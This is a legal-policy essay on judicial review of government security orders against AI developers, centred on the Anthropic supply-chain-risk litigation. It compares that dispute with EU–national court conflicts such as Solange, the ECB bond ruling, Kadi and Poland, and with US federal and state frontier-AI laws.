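From 1984, the *Chevron* doctrine required federal courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now have to decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's reading persuasive, and if Congress gave the agency discretion, they have to respect that discretion within the limits Congress set.

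*Loper Bright* concerned the meaning of law, and courts still defer to agencies on facts, predictions and policy choices. A judge can therefore decide independently what "supply chain risk" means, then defer to the department on whether a particular supplier poses one.

Judges defer more on that second question when national security is involved. Officials may have classified evidence and experience assessing threats, and a mistaken court order could lead to deaths. Voters can also hold a president, but not a judge, responsible for a military failure. The Supreme Court has nonetheless refused to leave such questions entirely to the government, saying in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) that security concerns do not justify "abdication of the judicial role".

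The two courts in the Anthropic litigation interpreted that balance differently. The D.C. Circuit said it owed the department "more deference" on national security assessments, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case. Lin also accepted that she owed deference, but she held that even maximum deference could not justify the designation under the older statute, because the department had given no concrete reason to suspect Anthropic would secretly sabotage its software.

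The D.C. Circuit's ruling shows why *Loper Bright*, which regulated companies generally welcomed, may not help them much in security cases. The majority analyzed the 2018 Act in detail and read it broadly. A broader reading makes more of the case depend on the department's predictions, to which judges still defer.

### The exclusion for export controls

Courts review export controls even less than other security decisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the most likely basis for Commerce's order against Fable 5, exempts the department's work under the act from most of the APA (50 U.S.C. § 4821). The exemption covers the rules on public notice and comment and the provisions for judicial review (5 U.S.C. §§ 701–706). A company therefore can't use the APA to argue that Commerce's licence requirement was arbitrary, ignored the evidence or lacked an adequate explanation.

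The first remaining claim is that the order violates the Constitution. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a former CIA employee could not challenge his dismissal under the APA, but the Supreme Court let his constitutional claims proceed because Congress had not clearly excluded them. An American developer could likewise argue that Commerce violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its opinions, or the Fifth Amendment by denying it fair procedure.

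A fair-procedure claim can succeed without changing the outcome. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought wind-farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. Although the statute barred courts from reviewing his decision, the D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. The ruling did not give Ralls a right to keep the wind farms.

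A developer could also claim that Commerce acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers, but such claims are hard to win. When the textile company Changji Esquel challenged its place on Commerce's list of restricted firms, the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2022 that it would have to show a plain violation of a clear and mandatory prohibition, and the company lost. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football. Showing only that Commerce had stretched its statute would probably not be enough.

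Another argument is that software is speech, so requiring a licence to share it is censorship. An appeals court panel accepted this for encryption source code in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. The argument would be weaker for a model such as Fable 5, because customers use it over the internet and never receive its code.

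### The dispute over Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024, under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the case, describes how this arrangement became a national security dispute.

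In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

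Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential to national security.

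Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. The formal designations followed on 3 March.

The department's written case was thin, consisting mainly of a four-page memorandum assessing the risk by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract. The department's rules for the older statute assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. He also wrote that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a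 deal.

### "An adversary" and "any person"

The first of the two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010 and lets the department exclude suppliers from its most sensitive information systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the 2018 Act. The two define a supply-chain risk similarly, but the small differences mattered.

| Question | California, § 3252 | D.C. Circuit, § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
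| Whose conduct counts? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Do openly stated restrictions qualify? | No | Yes, if the supplier builds them into the product |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it responded to a refused contract term |
| Did the company need a hearing first? | Yes, because there was no emergency | No, because the matter was urgent |
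| Final ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September, by 2 to 1 |

The statutory rulings are compatible because a supplier can be "any person" without being "an adversary". The D.C. Circuit relied on that difference. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", which does not require bad intent. According to National Law Review, Anthropic manipulated Claude in this sense by training it not to perform certain tasks.

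The majority's best argument is that a commander who relies on Claude needs to know it will work, and a refusal at a critical moment does the same damage whether the supplier acted from malice or principle. MeriTalk reports that Katsas pointed to tasks Claude had refused to perform for government users, and to a disagreement about whether Anthropic's contract allowed the department to use the model in an overseas operation. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, also argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that officials who answer to the public, not a software company, should decide how to fight a war.

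Judge Henderson dissented because she thought that the 2018 Act applies only where there is deception and that Anthropic's openly stated restrictions involved none. If a supplier "manipulates" a product by insisting on limits that the department dislikes, almost any firm that negotiates firmly could be a security risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Kevin Frazier makes the related criticism that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words point to different threats.

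The courts also drew different conclusions from Anthropic's control over its models. In California, the company gave undisputed evidence that it could not see, change or switch off a model once the department had installed it, and the government then dropped its claim that Anthropic might interfere during an operation. In Washington, the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the models and might supply altered ones later, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account of the ruling.

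Lin answered that the department tests every new model and decides whether to install it. Some risk remains, because tests can miss hidden behaviour. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that the same is true of rival models. The black-box argument therefore supports testing all AI suppliers carefully, but it only weakly supports excluding Anthropic alone.

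The constitutional rulings are much harder to reconcile than the statutory ones. Lin thought the officials' words showed retaliation. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" when he announced the ban, and Michael had treated its statements to the press as part of the risk in his memorandum. Lin added that the same two restrictions had been in place while the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance. The government replied that it had tolerated Amodei's public advocacy for years and acted only after Anthropic refused its terms, and the D.C. Circuit agreed with the government.

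The California case covered the President's and Hegseth's announcements as well as the designation, so Lin judged more openly hostile measures. That explains part of the disagreement. But she also found the designation itself retaliatory, and it arose from the same quarrel and involved the same officials as the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld.

### What the split left in force

Lin cancelled the designation under the older statute and permanently barred the government from enforcing its wider bans, a substantial victory for Anthropic. The government had conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order against all business with Anthropic, and the company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

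But her judgment could not apply to the designation under the 2018 Act. Anthropic can sell to civilian agencies, and military contractors can use Claude in their other work, but not in work for the department. The National Law Review advises contractors to treat the order as binding despite the California ruling. Depending on their contracts, they may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products, report that use, and remove the products from military work.

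Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes that the government had to win only once. Suppose each legal basis for an order has a 40% chance of surviving in court. A company then has a 60% chance of defeating an order that rests on one basis. If the cases are independent, its chance falls to 36% with two bases and 22% with three. These figures assume that each basis would support the whole order. In Anthropic's case, the surviving basis supported less than the whole order, so the California ruling still mattered.

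An agency can't make retaliation lawful by citing a different statute. But the first court's finding of a constitutional violation did not defeat every version of the order here, because the second court examined the motive again and disagreed.

A government order may stay in force even after a company wins its challenge in court. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that the government should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, a chance to respond before listing it as a Chinese military company. The court sent the decision back to the agency without cancelling it. This makes sense if the agency may well reach the same result lawfully, but the company stays on the list while it waits for a new decision.

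Neither court settled the original argument over Claude. Lin did not decide whether Anthropic's two restrictions were wise, and the D.C. Circuit held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. A department that wants an AI model for every lawful use and a developer that refuses to supply one can obey the courts and still disagree. Only Congress could settle the matter for all suppliers, by deciding which military uses of AI are lawful.

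### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026) in the legal news service Law360.

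Full courts seldom grant requests for rehearing, but the dissent and the conflict with California improve Anthropic's chances. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample. The request was still pending in late November, nearly nine months after the designation.

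### Buying models and licensing them

The litigation is about the government's power as a customer. Any customer may refuse a product, and a military has unusually good reasons to insist on one that works. A power to license models would be different, because the government could use it to stop a developer from selling to anyone. The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" is weak evidence of how judges would interpret a licensing statute. Its deference on security findings is more likely to carry over to licensing cases.

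A developer's speech might be better protected against a licensing agency than against a government customer. Courts give the government some extra freedom to restrict the speech of its own employees and contractors, as long as its interests outweigh their right to speak. Lin held that this more lenient test did not apply, because a government-wide ban and a boycott went well beyond managing a contract. Punishing a critic by refusing a licence would be even further from ordinary purchasing, so the stricter test should apply.

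On everything else, a developer's ability to challenge a decision in court depends on how Congress writes the statute. The 2018 supply-chain Act gave Anthropic a court to go to, a deadline and a standard of review. The export-control law withholds ordinary judicial review. A company may therefore find it easier to contest an exclusion from military contracts than a licence requirement, even though the licence requirement can cut off many more customers.

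Supply-chain powers could also affect more AI companies. Howard and Lerman (2026), in *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence*, describe new federal restrictions on the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a sign that the government increasingly relies on these powers. A Chinese company is closer to the foreign threats that Henderson thought Congress had in mind, so the restrictions may raise fewer doubts about how far the powers extend.

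### Making court review effective

Judges can assess an order only if they can see it and the reasons for it. In the California case, the government publicly filed its whole record, and Lin could compare Michael's memorandum with the evidence and with his emails. An unpublished letter that states no reasons, such as the one Commerce sent about Fable 5, gives a court much less to examine. Where secrecy is necessary, a statute can let judges read the classified part privately and require the agency to publish the rest.

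The law also needs a standard that an order can fail to meet. "Trust" is a poor one, because a judge can't easily show that an official was wrong to distrust someone. A standard that would justify an order against nearly every supplier is no better, because officials could then target any supplier they dislike. Section 3252 is more useful because it requires the Secretary to consider less intrusive measures and tell Congress why they would not work. Judge Lin could check this, and found that the Secretary's letters to Congress did not discuss any such measures.

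Quick interim relief matters because companies lose customers long before a final judgment. The department's deadline for removing Anthropic's products, for example, passed more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. But a faster ruling would not have changed the outcome, since the judges refused to suspend the order.

This problem will be worse for dangerous models. Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of winning, but the government says that wrongly suspending its order would do 20 times as much harm as wrongly leaving it in force. On Posner's formula, the court should leave the order in force, because 0.9 × 1 is less than 0.1 × 20. If judges accept the government's estimate without checking it, an agency can defeat almost any request for a suspension by predicting a catastrophe. An independent technical assessment in the first week or two would help judges decide whether the estimate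 is plausible. Judges could also suspend only part of an order, such as by restoring general access to a model while its most dangerous capabilities stay blocked.

Finally, a successful challenge to one order has to apply to parallel orders too. Congress could require an agency to declare all its legal grounds at once and let one court hear every challenge to them. A finding of retaliation would then apply to every version of the order, so the agency could not fall back on another. The drawback is that one court's mistake would also affect every version. If the D.C. Circuit panel had heard the whole dispute, Anthropic might have lost its protection against the wider bans too.

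## Courts in Europe that each claim the last word

The US Supreme Court could resolve the disagreement between the two American courts over Anthropic if it chose to hear the case. No higher court can settle disputes between the EU's Court of Justice and the member states' constitutional courts. For half a century these courts have disagreed about who decides how far EU law reaches, yet they have mostly avoided an open clash.

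The EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg has held since *Costa v ENEL* (1964) that EU law overrides conflicting national law, a principle known as primacy. It argued that EU law could not apply uniformly if each country could set it aside. In 1970 it applied the principle to national constitutions too.

Several national constitutional courts accept the primacy of EU law only within limits that they claim the right to enforce. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasons that the member states gave the EU certain powers by treaty and kept the rest. An EU body that goes beyond those powers acts *ultra vires*, and German authorities must disregard the act. The court also protects the core of the German constitution, its "constitutional identity", against EU law.

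Each side has a serious argument against letting the other decide where the EU's powers end. The Court of Justice, deciding alone, could extend those powers by reading the treaties generously, while national courts, each deciding for itself, could set 27 different limits under the same treaties. The German court acknowledges both dangers in *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), its summary of a ruling on the European Central Bank (ECB).

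Constitutional pluralism is the view that the system can work without deciding which court's claim to the last word is right. Each court keeps its claim but seldom acts on it, gives its reasons when it does, and takes account of the other courts. Kelemen and Pech, in *The Uses and Abuses of Constitutional Pluralism* (2019), call this a "fudge" that scholars devised to prevent a war between judges. They concede that it worked for a time.

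### The *Solange* rulings

Around 1970 a German trading company lost a deposit because it had not exported all the maize meal its licence covered. The Court of Justice upheld the deposit rule, and the Federal Constitutional Court then had to consider whether the rule violated the company's rights under the German constitution.

The German court answered on 29 May 1974 that it would check the law of the European Community, the EU's predecessor, against German rights *solange*, "as long as", the Community had no comparable catalogue of rights adopted by a parliament. The condition appears in the headnote to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Solange I-Beschluß* (1974). The judges split five to three, according to Lang (2025). The majority then found that the deposit rule violated no German right, so the court claimed a power of review but did not block the rule.

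Over the next twelve years the Court of Justice built up a body of rulings on fundamental rights. The Community's institutions promised to respect those rights, and every member state was by then a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 22 October 1986* (1986), in a case about imported mushrooms, held that the German court would no longer review Community legislation against German rights as long as the Court of Justice generally protected rights to a similar standard.

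This is conditional acceptance. The German court set a condition, the European Court of Justice changed its practice, and the German court then suspended its objection but kept the right to revive it. No parliament had adopted a binding catalogue of rights by 1986, and the EU's own charter became binding only in 2009, so the German court settled for less than it had originally asked for.

The threat's effect is uncertain. The Court of Justice had already recognised fundamental rights in the maize case itself, and did so again two weeks before the first *Solange* ruling. The German judges may have sped up a change that had already begun.

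Their threat was credible because the Court of Justice depends on national judges and officials to apply its rulings. It has no police or bailiffs in Germany, and German officials obey their own constitutional court. If that court declared an EU rule inapplicable, the rule would lose its force in the Community's largest economy.

Carrying out the threat would also hurt Germany, which explains why the court used it so rarely. Suppose an open conflict would do Germany 10 units of harm by creating legal uncertainty and encouraging other national courts. An EU ruling that does 3 units of harm once is not worth resisting. But if accepting the ruling leads to the same harm every year, the total reaches 12 in four years, and resistance is worthwhile if it ends the practice. The threat therefore deters serious or lasting overreach, but not small errors.

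The court later built similar restraint into its own tests. From 2000, anyone challenging an EU act on rights grounds had to show that EU protection of rights had declined in general, not just failed in one case. From 2010, the court would find that an EU act exceeded the EU's powers (*ultra vires*) only if the breach was manifest and structurally significant, and only after the Court of Justice had had a chance to rule.

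This procedure worked peacefully at first. In 2014 the German court asked the Court of Justice whether an ECB plan to buy government bonds was lawful, and indicated that it thought not. The Court of Justice upheld the plan, subject to safeguards such as a ban on announcing purchases in advance, and the German court accepted that ruling in 2016.

### The ruling on bond purchases

The next dispute was over a different programme of buying government bonds, which the ECB launched in March 2015 to raise inflation to just under 2%. By November 2019 the ECB and the national central banks had bought about €2.1 trillion of public debt. German complainants argued that the programme went beyond monetary policy, which is the ECB's job, into economic policy, which mostly belongs to the member states. The Court of Justice upheld the programme in December 2018.

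On 5 May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow that judgment. It applied a lenient test, under which it must accept even a doubtful ruling from the Court of Justice as long as the reasoning uses recognised methods and is not objectively arbitrary. It found that the judgment failed even this test, because the Court of Justice had ignored the programme's effects on savers, tenants, shareholders and companies that survived only because of low interest rates. It also objected that the Court of Justice, which was responsible for checking the ECB, had let it enlarge its own powers by looking only for "manifest" errors.

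The German judges found that the ECB had not shown that it weighed the side effects of the purchases against their benefits. Without that assessment, they could not decide whether the purchases themselves were disproportionate. They also accepted, despite "considerable concerns", the Court of Justice's finding that the programme was not illegal financing of governments.

The court had no authority over the ECB, so it directed its orders at German institutions. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would have to stop taking part after three months unless the ECB showed in a new decision that the programme was proportionate. The government and parliament had to press the ECB to assess whether it was.

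The EU institutions conceded nothing in public. On 8 May the Court of Justice restated that only it could find that an EU institution had broken EU law, and two days later the President of the Commission said that the Court always has the final word. European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB's Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)* records both replies.

The practical question was settled more quietly, through the Bundesbank, as the chronology in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the Second Senate of 29 April 2021* (2021) shows. The Bundesbank asked the ECB for its reasoning. The ECB's Governing Council discussed the programme's costs and benefits on 3 and 4 June, and later that month published an account of the discussion and agreed to release confidential documents. The Bundesbank passed the documents to the finance ministry on 26 June, and members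 of parliament could read them in a secure room. On 2 July, 58 days after the judgment, a broad majority in parliament voted that the ECB had met the court's requirements.

A few members objected that the documents were in English, partly classified and insufficient. Some of the original complainants went back to court to see the documents and force the Bundesbank out of the programme. The court turned them down in April 2021. It held that the government and parliament had wide discretion over how to comply, and that it did not have to decide whether the ECB's assessment was adequate in every respect, according to *Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution* (2021).

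The Commission nonetheless opened an infringement case against Germany in June 2021, as Euronews' *Brussels begins legal action against Germany over controversial ECB ruling* (2021) reported. The bond purchases were no longer at stake by then, but the Commission was concerned about the precedent. It closed the case on 2 December without going to court. According to EU Law Live's *PSPP*, Germany had formally affirmed the primacy of EU law, and its government had promised to do what it could to prevent another such ruling.

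| Institution | What it gave up | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| ECB | Published its weighing of costs and benefits and released confidential papers | The programme, with total net asset purchases continuing at €20 billion a month |
| Federal Constitutional Court | Left others to judge whether the ECB had met its condition | Its judgment, and its claim to review EU acts |
| German government | Promised to uphold primacy and try to avoid a repeat | The Bundesbank's place in the programme |
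| European Commission | Closed its case without a ruling | Its position that only the Court of Justice can review EU acts |

The Court of Justice is missing from the table because it conceded nothing. The German government's promise was weaker than it looks, because a government can't tell an independent court how to rule.

The judgment was a modest check on the ECB. The public got a fuller explanation, but the German court tested only whether an explanation existed and whether German politicians had considered it, so a merely presentable assessment might have passed. The judgment also came in the first months of the pandemic and put at risk a programme that supported the whole euro area.

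### Kadi and the UN's sanctions list

The Court of Justice rejects outside review of its own rulings, but it has treated the UN Security Council much as the German court treated the European Community. In October 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it associated with al-Qaeda. UN members had to freeze the assets of people on the list, and the EU froze Kadi's without showing him the evidence or giving him a hearing. He denied supporting terrorism.

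A lower EU court held in 2005 that it had almost no power to review measures that carried out Security Council decisions. On 3 September 2008 the Court of Justice disagreed. It left the UN list alone but annulled the EU regulation that applied it to Kadi, because the EU had violated his right to defend himself and his right to property. It kept the freeze on his assets in place for up to three months so the EU could correct the procedure.

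The Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply, and listed him again. He sued again and won in 2010. The Court of Justice confirmed the result on 18 July 2013, holding that the EU must be able to support at least one of its stated reasons with evidence, which it could not do for Kadi. The UN committee had already removed him from its list in October 2012, 11 years after adding him.

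Security Council sanctions work only if national authorities freeze the money, so a court that could stop the EU from freezing it had some leverage. In December 2009, 15 months after the first judgment, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the al-Qaeda list. It strengthened the office in June 2011. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the person now comes off the list after 60 days unless the sanctions committee unanimously decides to keep them on it or a committee member refers the case to the Security Council.

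The timing suggests that the Kadi ruling contributed to the UN's reforms of its sanctions procedures, but it was not the only cause. The Security Council had begun improving the procedures in 2006, and courts in Canada and Britain also ruled against parts of the sanctions system in 2009 and 2010. In 2013 the Court of Justice found that the UN procedure still did not provide effective judicial protection, so it continued its own review instead of suspending it, as Germany's Constitutional Court had done in *Solange II*.

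### Krisch and his critics

Nico Krisch's *Beyond Constitutionalism* (2010) defends leaving final authority unsettled, both in Europe and globally. His chapter *The case for pluralism in postnational law*, which draws on the book, uses Kadi as an example of how an individual can benefit from this, because a strict hierarchy with the UN at the top would have left Kadi with little protection.

Krisch mainly argues that powerful governments would write a global constitution and build their advantages into it, as the Security Council's permanent members did with their vetoes, whereas an order without a settled hierarchy gives weaker institutions more room to resist. Krisch adds that people's loyalties are divided. In a 2003 survey, 54% of respondents in the EU considered themselves Europeans as well as citizens of their own country, so neither Europe nor their country had their full allegiance.

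He also argues that leaving principles open makes practical settlements easier. The bond dispute supports this argument. The ECB could hand papers to the Bundesbank, and the German court could accept the outcome, without either conceding its position on whether the court had power over the ECB.

A national court may resist for bad reasons. Krisch responds to a reviewer who raised this danger in *LJIL Symposium Vol 25-2* (2012). He grants that it is plausible and that no outside legal rule would prevent it, but he regards such conflicts as an honest reflection of disagreement about where people want decisions made.

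Kelemen and Pech think this danger disqualifies pluralism, because pluralism depended on judges acting in good faith and offered no answer when governments took control of them. Hungary's constitutional court, which they describe as captured by the ruling party, claimed in 2016 that it could review EU measures for violations of Hungary's historical identity. The government used that idea to defend breaking EU asylum law. In 2018 it added a duty to protect this identity to the constitution, without defining the identity.

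Poland's government did something similar in a 2018 paper defending its changes to the judiciary, citing both the German court and Neil MacCormick, the Scottish philosopher whose work inspired constitutional pluralism. Kelemen and Pech compare such arguments to nullification. Some American states used that doctrine to claim a right to ignore federal laws, and segregationists later revived it to resist integrated schools. Kelemen and Pech want to replace pluralism with the plain primacy of EU law.

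Kelemen and Pech's evidence shows that the doctrine was useful to these governments, but not that it caused their behaviour. They point out that Poland's government changed the courts through ordinary laws that violated Poland's own constitution. A government willing to do that would probably have defied the EU without the doctrine. Still, the German example made defiance look more respectable, and Poland's prime minister publicly praised the bond ruling in May 2020.

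### Poland's challenge and the reply

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal challenged the EU's Court of Justice in two judgments in 2021. In July it rejected the Court of Justice's power to order Poland to suspend a chamber that disciplined judges. On 7 October it declared parts of the EU treaties, as the Court of Justice interpreted them, incompatible with the Polish constitution. In particular, it denied that Polish courts could use EU law to examine whether other judges' appointments were lawful.

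The Tribunal's own appointments also raised doubts. In December 2015 a new parliamentary majority elected three judges to Tribunal seats that the previous parliament had already filled. A year later the Tribunal put forward candidates for its presidency although eight of the 14 judges present refused to vote.

The Polish and German rulings used similar language but made different demands. The German court asked for an explanation, set a deadline and accepted the answer. The Polish Tribunal gave the EU no way to satisfy it except to stop protecting judicial independence in Poland. Its rulings also shielded the government that had chosen some of the Tribunal's judges, whereas the German court had ruled against its own government and parliament.

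The EU's first effective responses were financial. In October 2021 the Court of Justice fined Poland €1 million a day for failing to suspend the disciplinary system, and the Commission held back pandemic recovery funds. Poland replaced the disciplinary chamber in 2022, but the wider conflict continued until voters removed the governing party in late 2023.

The Court of Justice did not rule on the Tribunal's judgments until 18 December 2025, more than four years after the second one. *Rule of law* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) reports that the Court found against Poland on every point. It held that the Tribunal was not an independent court because of the irregular appointments. It also held that no national court may decide for itself where the EU's powers end or refuse to follow the Court of Justice. A national court with doubts may only refer a question to the Court of Justice.

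The second part of that ruling applies well beyond Poland. Wahl (2026), in *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence*, reads it as rejecting both grounds on which national courts have claimed the power to override EU law. On that reading, the German court would have to abandon its doctrine to comply. This is close to what Kelemen and Pech recommended.

But declaring a final arbiter did not create one in practice. The Tribunal replied that the judgment wrongly assumed that EU law had primacy over Polish law, according to Brussels Signal's *EU's top court rules that Polish Constitutional Court is illegitimate* (2025). By then Poland's new government had its own dispute with the Tribunal, whose judges had gone unpaid for months, according to Polskie Radio. Fines, withheld funds and an election had changed Poland's policy more than any statement of principle had.

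Krisch's theory also handles the Polish case poorly. He would give an institution respect in proportion to its democratic support and its fairness to outsiders. By that standard, a tribunal with irregularly appointed judges deserved little respect. But he leaves each institution to apply the standard itself, and the Court of Justice was a party to the dispute when it applied a similar one in 2025.

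Strict primacy of EU law would have left Poland's Tribunal without a respectable precedent, but it would also have removed the pressure that got the ECB to explain itself and that may have prompted stronger protection of rights after 1974. A compromise would be to take objections seriously only from independent courts that name a condition the other side can meet, which would have admitted Germany's objections but not Poland's.

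### How much of this applies to AI regulators

The German disputes ended peacefully because the courts expected to deal with each other for decades, published their reasons, and had independent judges, and because Germany could not easily leave the EU. Regulators of frontier AI in different countries only partly meet these conditions.

The US Department of Commerce and the European Commission will both deal with the same few developers each time a new model appears, but they will deal mainly with those companies rather than with each other. Germany's Constitutional Court can refer a question to the Court of Justice and wait for the answer before ruling, whereas the Commission has no such procedure for asking Commerce why it restricted a model. Commerce and Commission officials may also leave within a few years, while German constitutional judges serve for 12.

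The EU treaties require the Commission to explain its legal acts, but Commerce gave no basis for its order against Fable 5. The Commission could ask Commerce for one, as the German court did with the ECB, but it would have less to bargain with than the court had. The ECB needed the Bundesbank's participation, while Commerce could enforce its order against an American company without European help.

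A country that leaves the EU loses guaranteed access to its single market. Britain accepted that loss in 2020, but Poland and Hungary did not. The United States and the EU have no shared system of AI regulation to leave, though a clash could still damage trade between them.

Both sides have independent judges, but neither side's courts can overturn the other government's orders.

Conditional acceptance could still work where one regulator relies on another's safety tests. A European authority might accept American results as long as the testers published their methods and covered an agreed list of dangers, and do its own testing if they stopped. European aviation regulators moved in this direction after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes by insisting on examining the design themselves. Conditional acceptance would mainly help when American regulators are too lax, because refusing to rely on their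 tests would not lift an American block.

The reasoning in Kadi could be used to check overreach by AI regulators. If the Commission restricted a model in Europe only because Commerce had called it dangerous, the developer could ask an EU court to require evidence for at least one of the stated reasons. The court could annul the European restriction if the Commission had no such evidence. Judges might defer more on a technical prediction about AI than they did on one man's past conduct in Kadi. The American order would remain in force whatever they decided, but a second regulator would be less likely to restrict a model because of the first's unsupported accusation.

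## Federal and state authority over frontier AI in the United States

The federal government and the states, unlike the United States and the European Union, have a final arbiter on questions of law. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law, and the Supreme Court decides when the two conflict. But as of December 2026, Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models for the courts to apply. California, New York and Illinois have written their own, and President Trump has tried to override state AI laws without waiting for Congress.

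### How federal law displaces state law

Congress can write a statute that explicitly displaces state law, which is called express preemption. The main current example is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most powerful AI models. As introduced in July 2026, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" on transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast.

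Conflict preemption applies even when a federal law has no express preemption clause. If a company can't obey both a federal and a state law, or if the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one, the federal law prevails. Suppose Congress required developers to keep a model's security flaws secret until they had fixed them, while a state required publication within three days. The federal law would override the state's publication requirement but leave the rest of the state law in force.

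When Congress regulates a subject thoroughly enough, field preemption bars states from adding their own rules, even identical ones. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state penalty for breaking federal rules on the registration of foreigners, although the state had copied the federal requirement. If Congress created a detailed licensing system for large training runs, courts might strike down a state licensing requirement for the same reason. No such federal system exists, so a developer would struggle to argue field preemption today.

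An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law. The President can direct federal officials and use powers that Congress or the Constitution gives him, but an order cannot give him new powers. A federal agency's regulation can override state law only if a statute authorises the agency to make it. An order against state AI laws therefore has to work indirectly, for instance through lawsuits, regulations or conditions on federal money.

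### Floors and ceilings

A federal floor lets states set stricter rules, while a ceiling forbids them. If Congress required developers to report serious AI incidents within seven days as a floor, Illinois could keep its 72-hour deadline, but California would have to shorten its 15-day one. If the seven days were a ceiling, Illinois could no longer require reports within 72 hours.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, cites the Clean Air Act as a model of a federal floor, because states may go beyond many of the act's standards. States can also set ceilings on local regulation. Illinois reserved AI regulation for the state when it passed its frontier law, so its cities can't add their own rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

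A federal floor protects the public if the federal regulator is lax, because a state can still demand more, but it doesn't protect a company from an excessive state rule. A federal ceiling does, but it also stops states from responding to a danger that the federal regulator ignores. Neither restrains the federal regulator, so neither would have helped Anthropic when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5.

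### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws cover nearly the same companies. They apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and reserve the heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California passed the first, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and the state then amended it to match California's law more closely. Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026.

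A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and must follow it. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. None of the three laws requires state approval before a release. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge it.

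| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | In stages from 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
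| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
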